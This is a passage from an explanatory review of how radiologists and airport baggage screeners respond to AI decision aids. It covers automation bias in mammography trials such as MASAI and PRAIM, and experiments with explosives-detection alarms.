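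A study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI system's recommended category, and finally with that category and a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the system. Half of the cases were malignant. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

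The radiologists saw the advice before making a decision in half of the altered cases and after making a first judgment in the other half.

| | Advice alone | Advice with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first: followed the wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice second: gave up a correct judgment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The second row probably understates how easily the radiologists gave up a correct judgment, because it counts all 180 readings, including any in which the first judgment was already wrong. Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first reading as a safeguard, but the error rates in the two rows are nearly the same. The comparison is rough because the rows measure slightly different errors. Still, it gives little reason to think that committing to a judgment first protects a reader who then sees contrary advice.

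Experience again helped somewhat. When radiologists saw the advice alone and first, the two least experienced followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had 60 readings, so the difference was seven readings.

Other studies have found weaker or more mixed effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists saw risk estimates from a language model, software that generates text. The researchers counted a trainee's category as correct if it fell in the right group (benign, uncertain or suspicious). The trainees were correct in 62.0% of cases when the estimate was wrong and in 72.7% otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger for their recommendations on what to do next, which were correct in 67.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong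 and in 84.0% otherwise. Perhaps doctors who doubt an alarming estimate are still reluctant to send the patient home.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, showed readers the real results of a commercial AI system, which classified each examination as a whole as positive or negative. Half of the women in the set had cancer. The readers' sensitivity and specificity moved towards those of the AI. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the readers or the AI performed better to begin with.

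Readers may also be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave the second opinion on cases that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a radiologist first (85.0%). The finding about wrong first opinions still suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to a previous opinion, a long-standing problem in double reading.

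### Scores, explanations and confidence

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reaches its results. Both could help users decide when to disagree with the system, but either could also make wrong advice more convincing.

Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Suppose a system gives scores above 80 to 60% of women with cancer and to 1% of healthy women. In a test set where half the women have cancer, 98% of those high scores would belong to women with cancer, compared with about 23% in a screening program with 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who learned to trust high scores on the test set would trust them far too much in screening.

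Risk labels can have the same effect. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Chen and colleagues counted 3,625 false positives in the "elevated risk" category of an AI system for digital mammograms and 7,365 in the "intermediate risk" category. They warned that recalls would rise sharply if radiologists felt obliged to act on every intermediate result.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Milan study, heatmaps roughly halved the share of cases in which radiologists followed wrong advice. The raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of these errors by about 60%. The adjusted estimates were smaller, at 44% and 39%, but the reduction was still statistically significant. The readings with heatmaps also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each case for the third time and had perhaps begun to notice that the advice could be wrong.

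In an experiment by Jabbour's team, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve it (63.9%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Dratsch's radiologists could also display a heatmap, but it did not prevent them from following wrong suggestions. A heatmap may help when it highlights a place where an expert can see that nothing is wrong, but it gives no reason to doubt the advice if it highlights the shadow that worries the reader.

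Advice can also change how sure readers feel without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave a reason for each change. They cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI when they changed the category, but mainly trust in the AI when they changed only their confidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a similar result from Susanne Gaube's team, which tested annotated advice on chest X-rays. The advice significantly improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists, while radiologists improved only slightly but became more confident. When the advice is wrong, a more confident reader has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

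### How far planted errors resemble real ones

In both the Dratsch and Milan experiments, 30% of the advice in the main test was wrong. The Milan researchers acknowledge that this is far above the error rate of a system in clinical use. They present their results as showing that wrong advice can sway readers, not as an estimate of how often it does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar point about the Dratsch study and adds that the study measured responses to a simulated product.

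A lower error rate would reduce total harm, but not necessarily in proportion. If 30% of advice is wrong and readers follow 36% of it, wrong advice misleads them in about 11% of cases. If 3% is wrong and they follow the same share, the figure is about 1%. But readers who rarely see an error may check less and follow a larger share of the errors that remain. In an editorial on the Taib study that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries that even experienced radiologists used to a good system could overlook a decline after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases.

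Taib's test set also had an unrealistic mix of errors, with equal numbers of missed cancers and falsely marked healthy women. Suppose an aid marks 85% of cancers and 5% of healthy women. In 1,000 women, five of them with cancer, it would falsely mark about 50 and miss fewer than one cancer on average. Nearly all of its errors would therefore be false marks, which experienced readers seem able to correct, so a study that weights both kinds of error equally cannot show the net effect of using the aid.

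Results can be quite different when a test does not select for the aid's errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested an approved system on mammograms from 150 women, half of them with cancer, and readers' average area under the ROC curve was higher with the AI than without it. That set also had far more cancer than a clinic sees, but the mistakes and their frequency came from the system itself, and the benefit of its correct advice outweighed the harm from its mistakes.

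## Have newer AI systems changed the result in breast screening?

Older CAD looked for features that engineers had chosen in advance. The newer systems use deep learning to learn useful features from large numbers of labeled mammograms, as Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues explain in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). ScreenPoint Medical developed one such system, Transpara, with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the labels covered more than 10,000 cancers and included places on earlier mammograms where a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. Older CAD tended to miss the same cancers that people missed, and software that has learned from human misses has a better chance of catching them.

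The newer systems also give a risk score for the whole examination, which a clinic can use to sort cases. Transpara's score runs from 1 to 10, and its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of screening examinations receive each score.

Older CAD put at least one mark on most healthy women's mammograms. In the main trial of Transpara, the software could place marks only on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, which left about three-quarters unmarked. The difference is partly a choice of setting. Engineers could have made the older software mark less too, but it would then have missed more cancers.

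### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which Kristina Lång of Lund University led in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the images. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

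The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. Differences in skill between radiologists therefore cannot explain the result, although the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added two years of follow-up.

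| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
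| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, detecting 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives. In Fenton's 2007 study, by contrast, older CAD led to many more recalls but almost no more cancers detected.

A more lenient criterion cannot explain this gain. By the formulas used for the earlier studies, d′ was 2.81 without AI and 3.03 with it. If the radiologists had reached a sensitivity of 80.5% only by calling more cases positive, they would have raised about 1,350 false alarms instead of 772.

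The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers planned to judge AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI group narrowly passed. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer) and *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) both reported a 12% reduction, a stronger claim than this result supports.

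Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, or from a chance difference between the groups. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but about 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed in the next two years. Each extra cancer found at screening adds to both the hits and the total number of known cancers, so sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if there had still been 93 interval cancers.

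### Other ways of using AI

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a replacement for one of two readers. In Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' judgments. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's scores and marks in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

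| Initial readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Replacing a radiologist with AI raised detection by 4% (95% interval 0% to 9%). Even with "AI alone", radiologists made the final decision on every case the software flagged.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every examination. The AI software, made by the Berlin company Vara, both sorted cases and advised radiologists. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the radiologist where to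 look.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, changed their judgment after 1,077, and found 204 cancers as a result. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer being found. The German radiologists had much better reason to heed an alert than users of older CAD had to heed a mark.

PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for cases tagged normal but switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the comparison group with a larger share of suspicious cases. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the case, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment. To check their method, the researchers ran a placebo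 comparison that should have shown no effect. It gave 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizable bias could remain.

The Korean study *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering the old question of whether an aid helps a single reader. Breast radiologists at six hospitals recorded a decision on each of 24,543 women, looked at the AI's score and marks, and then recorded a final decision. They found 123 cancers without the AI output and 140 with it, a gain of 13.8%. Recalls rose only from 1,100 to 1,113, so false positives fell slightly, from 977 to 973.

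The Korean study used the same sequential design that made older CAD look good in Texas, so the first reading may again understate what radiologists would find if they expected no help. The design could also hide cancers missed because of the software. If a radiologist dropped a correct recall after seeing a low score, the woman would usually have had no further tests, so her cancer would not have been counted. Still, recalls rose noticeably in Texas and hardly at all in Korea, which is a real difference between the two generations of software.

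| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Sorted cases and advised | 5.0 → 6.4 | 19 → 21 |
| PRAIM (adjusted) | Sorted cases and advised | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38 → 37 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two readers | 4.5 → 4.7 | about 4% fewer |
| AI-STREAM | Advised a single reader | 5.0 → 5.7 | 45 → 45 |

Programs in Hungary and Denmark have also reported gains. In Hungary, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women by using AI as an additional reader after two radiologists (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. ICT Health's *AI matches radiologists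 in breast cancer screening study* (2026) describes a British study of more than 175,000 women in which Google's AI was about as accurate as radiologists.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomized studies, including PRAIM, and found that detection was 22% higher with AI (95% interval 8% to 37%). They distrust this figure because radiologists' choices and changes over time could have inflated it. They treat MASAI as the main evidence but rate its certainty as moderate, because it tested one system in one program.

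### What caused the gain?

In MASAI, several things changed at once. The radiologists had a better algorithm, a sorted worklist, and a pile of high-scoring cases in which cancer was much more common than usual. In that pile they also had the software's opinion on top of two human ones. Lång and colleagues give the breakdown for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
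|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The researchers hoped to benefit from the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to recall more readily when they knew a case came from the high-scoring pile, and to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring cases. The change in prevalence was large enough to matter. Sorting moved 85% of the cancers that the Swedish radiologists found from a group with a prevalence of about 0.6% to one with a prevalence of at least 7%. A similar rise roughly halved the miss rate in the 2005 experiment with searches for tools.

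But MASAI had no group in which radiologists read sorted cases without knowing the scores, so it cannot show how much knowing them helped. The instruction to recall women in the top 1% of scores may also have had an effect, since that group contained 136 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in that group, so they did not follow the instruction blindly.

ScreenTrustCAD shows more clearly what the algorithm contributes by itself, because the first readers saw neither scores nor marks. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed and missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged, so the software and the radiologists made partly different errors. Adding the AI to two radiologists raised detection by 8%. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more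 likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had.

In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group after an alert, which is most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but that is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and may have caught some of them. Still, the figure suggests that detection improved mainly because the software flagged cancers that a reader had passed over.

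The 29% gain in MASAI was larger than the gains of 14% in Korea and 18% in Germany, but sorting may not be the reason. Hernström and colleagues suggest that both the software and the way radiologists used it may have contributed. Chance could also account for the difference, because the interval for MASAI runs from 9% to 51% and includes both smaller gains.

The same problem affects another of their suggestions, that radiologists learned to work with the AI during the trial. Detection was 20% higher with AI than without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% higher in the whole trial. Subtracting the earlier counts shows that, among the remaining women, the rate was 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it. The rate without AI had been 5.1 among the first 80,000 women, so some of the widening gap comes from a fall in detection without AI, which learning to use AI cannot explain.

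Running the software on the comparison group's mammograms would help separate these explanations. It would show how many cancers radiologists found, without knowing the score, in cases the software would have scored 10. The researchers did not do this during the trial, but they planned to store the mammograms so they could reanalyze them with updated software.

### What happened to cancers with low scores?

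Sorting examinations by score has a drawback if it makes radiologists less likely to find the cancers among the low-scoring ones. In MASAI, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. That takes about 100 hours at the pace Lång and colleagues assume, 50 examinations an hour. The radiologist also knows that the software scored these examinations as low risk.

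Among the first 40,000 women, single readers did catch 36 cancers with scores of 1 to 9, including six with scores of 7 or less. They may not have found all of these from the images alone, because about a quarter of the recalls in this group were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

These figures leave out the cancers that the single readers missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 55% of interval cancers had a score below 10. If the same was true of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI, about 50 had a score below 10. Single readers in the AI group probably found about 48 such cancers over the whole trial, if they continued at the rate of the first 40,000 women. By this rough estimate, they found only about half of the lower-scoring cancers that came to light within two years.

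A second reader would probably not have found many of the others. In retrospective studies, only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on earlier mammograms. A second reader who raised detection by 8%, as in Gromet's practice, would add about three cancers to the 36 but require almost 37,000 extra readings. The radiologists' time is better spent on the high-scoring cases, unless knowing the score makes the single reader much less careful.

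PRAIM provides a rough check on that, because the software scored every examination, including those that radiologists read without seeing its output:

| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the detection rate without the AI viewer, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the first column instead of 20. The shortfall is consistent with the "normal" tag making them less careful, as the absence of marks seemed to do with older CAD. Where the researchers measured reading times, the median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert.

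This evidence is weak, though. There were only 45 cancers, the figures are unadjusted, and radiologists may have moved suspicious cases to their usual software before submitting a report. If the tag had simply reassured them, they should also have recalled fewer women when they used the AI viewer, but they did not. Even if the loss of 16 cancers is real, it is small compared with the 204 that radiologists found after an alert.

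Eisemann and colleagues also estimated the effect of leaving the examinations tagged normal unread. The estimated gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. But this calculation counts only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out interval cancers, for which the researchers still needed two to three years of follow-up.

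### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Detecting more cancers is a benefit only if those cancers would eventually have caused harm. The first MASAI results included 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. Commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) after those results said researchers needed to find out whether the increase was overdiagnosis. Feig and Fenton had disagreed over the same issue with older CAD.

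The full trial gave a partial answer. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The AI group had 21 more cases of DCIS. Twelve of these extra cases were high-grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the group without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, concluded that the extra cancers pointed to a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

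That conclusion is plausible but premature. A small tumor that has not spread may be a dangerous cancer caught early, or one that would never have caused harm. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If most of the 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by more than 11.

More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the types with a poorer prognosis (43, compared with 59 in the other group) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38, compared with 48). Earlier detection should produce these differences, but the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

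The next round of screening should be more informative. If AI finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in that round, especially advanced ones. If the total number of cancers found stays higher in that group, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM, which found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. About 60% of the extra cancers were DCIS. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues accept that some of the increase could be overdiagnosis. In Korea, 11 of the 17 extra cancers were invasive, but the gain was mostly in small, slow-growing cancers.

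### Would it work elsewhere?

MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading center. The other studies partly address this limitation, because they found gains with different software, and PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers. But a clinic cannot assume that a system will work the same way on its own equipment. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British program in which the AI system would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's recommended threshold. Local calibration lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but an upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled that rate.

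The double reading used as the comparison in MASAI may also have been easier to beat than double reading in some other countries, because the second radiologist in that part of Sweden can see what the first one decided. If second readers tend to defer, they will catch fewer misses than the independent readers in Norway or Germany. American screening differs more from Sweden's. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it usually relies on one reader, annual examinations and tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices.

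The Swedish radiologists were also experienced. All but two had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced readers might do worse. PRAIM did not exclude any radiologists on grounds of experience, but the Korean study gives more detail. In a separate exercise that did not affect the women's care, radiologists who did not specialize in breast imaging read the same mammograms:

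| | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologists alone | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 1,690 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |
| Breast radiologists with AI | 140 | 1,113 |

The general radiologists gained more from the AI than the specialists did, but they also recalled more women. Even with the AI's help, they recalled significantly more women than the software alone would have, without finding more cancers. Only the specialists improved on the software's results, mainly by dismissing its false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the specialists, because their decisions determined which women had further tests and so which cancers could be counted.

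Radiologists could lose their skill at dismissing false alarms if they come to trust the software too much. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in MASAI, since false positives did not rise, but they warn that reliance could grow once studies have convinced readers that AI is safe. Radiologists who rely on the software could also miss cancers that it scores low, and counting false positives would not detect these misses. To detect them, a screening program would have to keep tracking interval cancers by AI score for years after the trial ends.

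## How does automated detection change baggage screening?

Baggage screeners have less time for each image than mammography readers. Many airports allow at most 15 seconds per bag, and European rules require a ten-minute break after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. The contents of a packed bag overlap in an X-ray image, so many machines show each bag from two angles. A complete bomb has an explosive charge, a detonator, a trigger and a power source, usually connected by wires, and screeners learn to recognize these parts. A bare explosive looks like a shapeless lump of harmless organic material, but it is still dangerous because someone could carry the other parts separately and assemble the bomb after the checkpoint.

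X-ray machines measure how strongly each part of a bag absorbs X-rays, which gives a clue to what it is made of. Explosives detection software uses this measurement to draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Some harmless things absorb X-rays much as explosives do, so they also set off alarms. Newer software detects guns and knives by their shape, according to CASRA, a Swiss center that studies airport security and trains screeners.

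### Who should judge the alarm?

An airport can let the screener decide whether an alarm is genuine (on-screen alarm resolution) or send every bag with an alarm to secondary search (automated decision). Most countries use automated decision, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). The others use on-screen alarm resolution to avoid searching every bag with a false alarm, which with some machines would mean a fifth of all bags.

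*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with unaided screening in two simulated experiments with professional screeners from two international airports. Automated decision gave the best detection. It also sent slightly more harmless bags to secondary search, but the researchers judged the increase acceptable and recommended that airports consider automated decision.

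How much the software helped depended on what screeners could already do. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without it, and it improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year on the job improved substantially at detecting both. Screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with such aids, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

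### Correct alarms that screeners overruled

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied when screeners heed an alarm by testing 122 airport screeners with three simulated aids. The first aid resembled machines then in use, and the second had a stricter criterion. The third was like the first but was switched on for only a quarter of bags, as an airport might do if it selected bags by passenger and flight risk. The table gives CASRA's figures and the values of d′ calculated from them.

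| Simulated aid | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | d′ of the aid | PPV | Alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like existing machines | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | 32% |

The first two aids were equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects, but screeners acted on far more of the second aid's alarms. They responded similarly to alarms from the first and third aids, although the third missed four-fifths of the explosives. Compliance therefore rose with positive predictive value (PPV), the share of an aid's alarms that are correct, as Meyer's account of warnings predicts.

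If 30% of alarms are genuine, a screener who judges every alarm correctly will act on 30% of them, so the close match between compliance and PPV does not show that screeners made mistakes. However, these screeners often acted on the wrong alarms. With the first aid, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Out of 100 bare explosives, the aid would have flagged 86, and screeners would have let about 43 of those through. They did act on correct alarms more often than on false ones, but a frame around a shapeless lump gave them little information for telling the two apart.

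They did much better with complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them, depending on the aid. Even the group whose aid flagged only 21% of explosives performed well on these, because its members could recognize the parts themselves.

Compliance may be lower at a real checkpoint, where explosives are rarer. The PPVs in the table imply that roughly 8 or 9% of the images contained explosives, whereas CASRA puts the share at airports at 1–2%, nearly all of it from covert tests and threat image projection. At 1.5%, the first aid would have a PPV of about 6% and the second about 15%. When PPV is below 50%, CASRA recommends that airports tell screeners to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search.

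Other baggage experiments have not always found false alarms more harmful than misses. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, participants worked alone or with an aid that tended either to miss targets or to raise false alarms. They reported targets faster with the aid that missed targets, but the two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on accuracy or speed.

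### What an extra search buys

European rules let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags if the airport's explosives detection is good enough. This speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. In a 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested the effect by hiding bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays without an aid, a second saw them in trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the same aid.

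The 98 screeners in the analysis each judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The aid flagged 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms acted on | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs missed when there was no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| Harmless images without an alarm called positive | 9% | 3% |

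The aided screeners found more bombs in trays than the unaided group. But both aided groups found a smaller share of the bombs than the software flagged by itself.

These rates allow an estimate of what automated decision would have achieved. The estimate assumes that screeners would have judged the images that triggered no alarm as they did in the experiment.

| | Bombs sent to search | Harmless images sent to search | d′ |
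|---|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener judges the alarm | 54% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Trays, every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Bags, screener judges the alarm | 39% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Bags, every alarm leads to a search | 80% | 13% | 2.0 |

Automated decision would have roughly doubled the detection of bombs in bags. It would also have sent more harmless bags to secondary search. But d′ would have risen too, so the gain comes partly from using software information that the screeners had disregarded, not just from a change of criterion.

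For bombs in bags, the policy leads to about nine extra searches per 100 harmless bags. If 1.5% of bags contained such a bomb, screeners would do about 15 extra searches for each additional one found. But most bombs at a checkpoint are tests. Real ones are so rare that an airport would do an enormous number of extra searches for each additional one found. The policy makes sense only because a single missed bomb could destroy an aircraft.

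Staffing needs also depend on how many bags the software flags. CASRA cites computer simulations in which airports could search every flagged bag without additional staff if the software flagged about 5% of bags, but the searches would be impractical if it flagged 20%.

### Bombs that set off no alarm

In the 2022 experiment, screeners missed most of the bombs that the aid had not flagged, 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues concluded that the screeners had relied on the aid too much. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than these rates suggest. Aided screeners found 54% of the bombs in trays and unaided screeners found fewer, so unaided screeners missed more than 46%. The 60% miss rate is not far above that, and it is based on only four bombs, which may have been unusually hard to see. For bombs in bags, the experiment had no unaided group for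 comparison.

When bombs are easier to recognize, screeners find most of those that the software misses. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, used complete bombs that were not hidden in electronics. The aid flagged 48 of the 64 bombs (75%), but screeners found 90–93% overall. Even if they acted on every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the aid missed. They typically took a little over three seconds to report a bomb.

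The researchers want screeners to keep looking for bombs under automated decision as well, because the software decides only on the bags it flags and the screener is the only check on the rest.

### What experts and novices gain

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students in a search for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid, which they could turn off or set to frame either the whole bag or the suspicious object, and they could change this at any time. Half of the bags contained a target. The aid raised an alarm for every target, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm on a harmless bag.

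| | d′ without aid | d′ with aid | c without aid | c with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

With the aid, the students became better at telling targets from harmless objects, although they remained far behind the screeners. They also marked the target's position correctly in 57% of cases, compared with 42% without the aid. The screeners' d′ hardly changed, but their criterion became more lenient. The values in the table correspond to a rise in hits from about 76% to 84% and in false alarms from about 6% to 9%. The screeners could have found those extra weapons by searching more bags, much like the radiologists whose recalls rose with older CAD.

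Surprisingly, the screeners agreed with the aid more than the students did. They reported a target after 76% of alarms, compared with 58% for students, and cleared 96% of bags without an alarm, compared with 88%. Higher agreement does not mean that they depended on the aid more, because a screener who can see a gun will agree with a correct alarm whether or not the alarm influenced the decision. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid chose to work without it, and Chavaillaz and colleagues left them out of these rates.

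Screeners' stated trust in an aid reveals little about how they will use it. In this experiment, students who reported more trust in the aid also complied with it more, but this was not true of screeners. In the 2022 experiment with bombs in electronics, stated trust was not significantly related to compliance or reliance.

Goh's dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (2005), examined what happens when the aid is taken away. People screened luggage first with an aid and then without it. Some saw a green circle around the suspected target, others saw a green border around the whole image, and a control group worked unaided both times. In the second session, people who had used an aid did better than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable version of the circle benefited most. Eye tracking showed that the circle led people to look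 longer at the target, which may have helped them learn what to look for.

The result suggests that an aid can train newcomers, at least over two sessions. It does not rule out a loss of skill among professionals who use one for years.

### Alarms in the wrong place

An explosives alarm can also distract a screener from another kind of weapon. If the software frames a harmless object in a bag that has a knife elsewhere, the screener may examine the object, decide that the alarm is false and clear the bag. Researchers call such an alarm a miscue. Huegli and colleagues summarize an experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students searched grayscale images for knives and missed most of them when the aid pointed to the wrong place.

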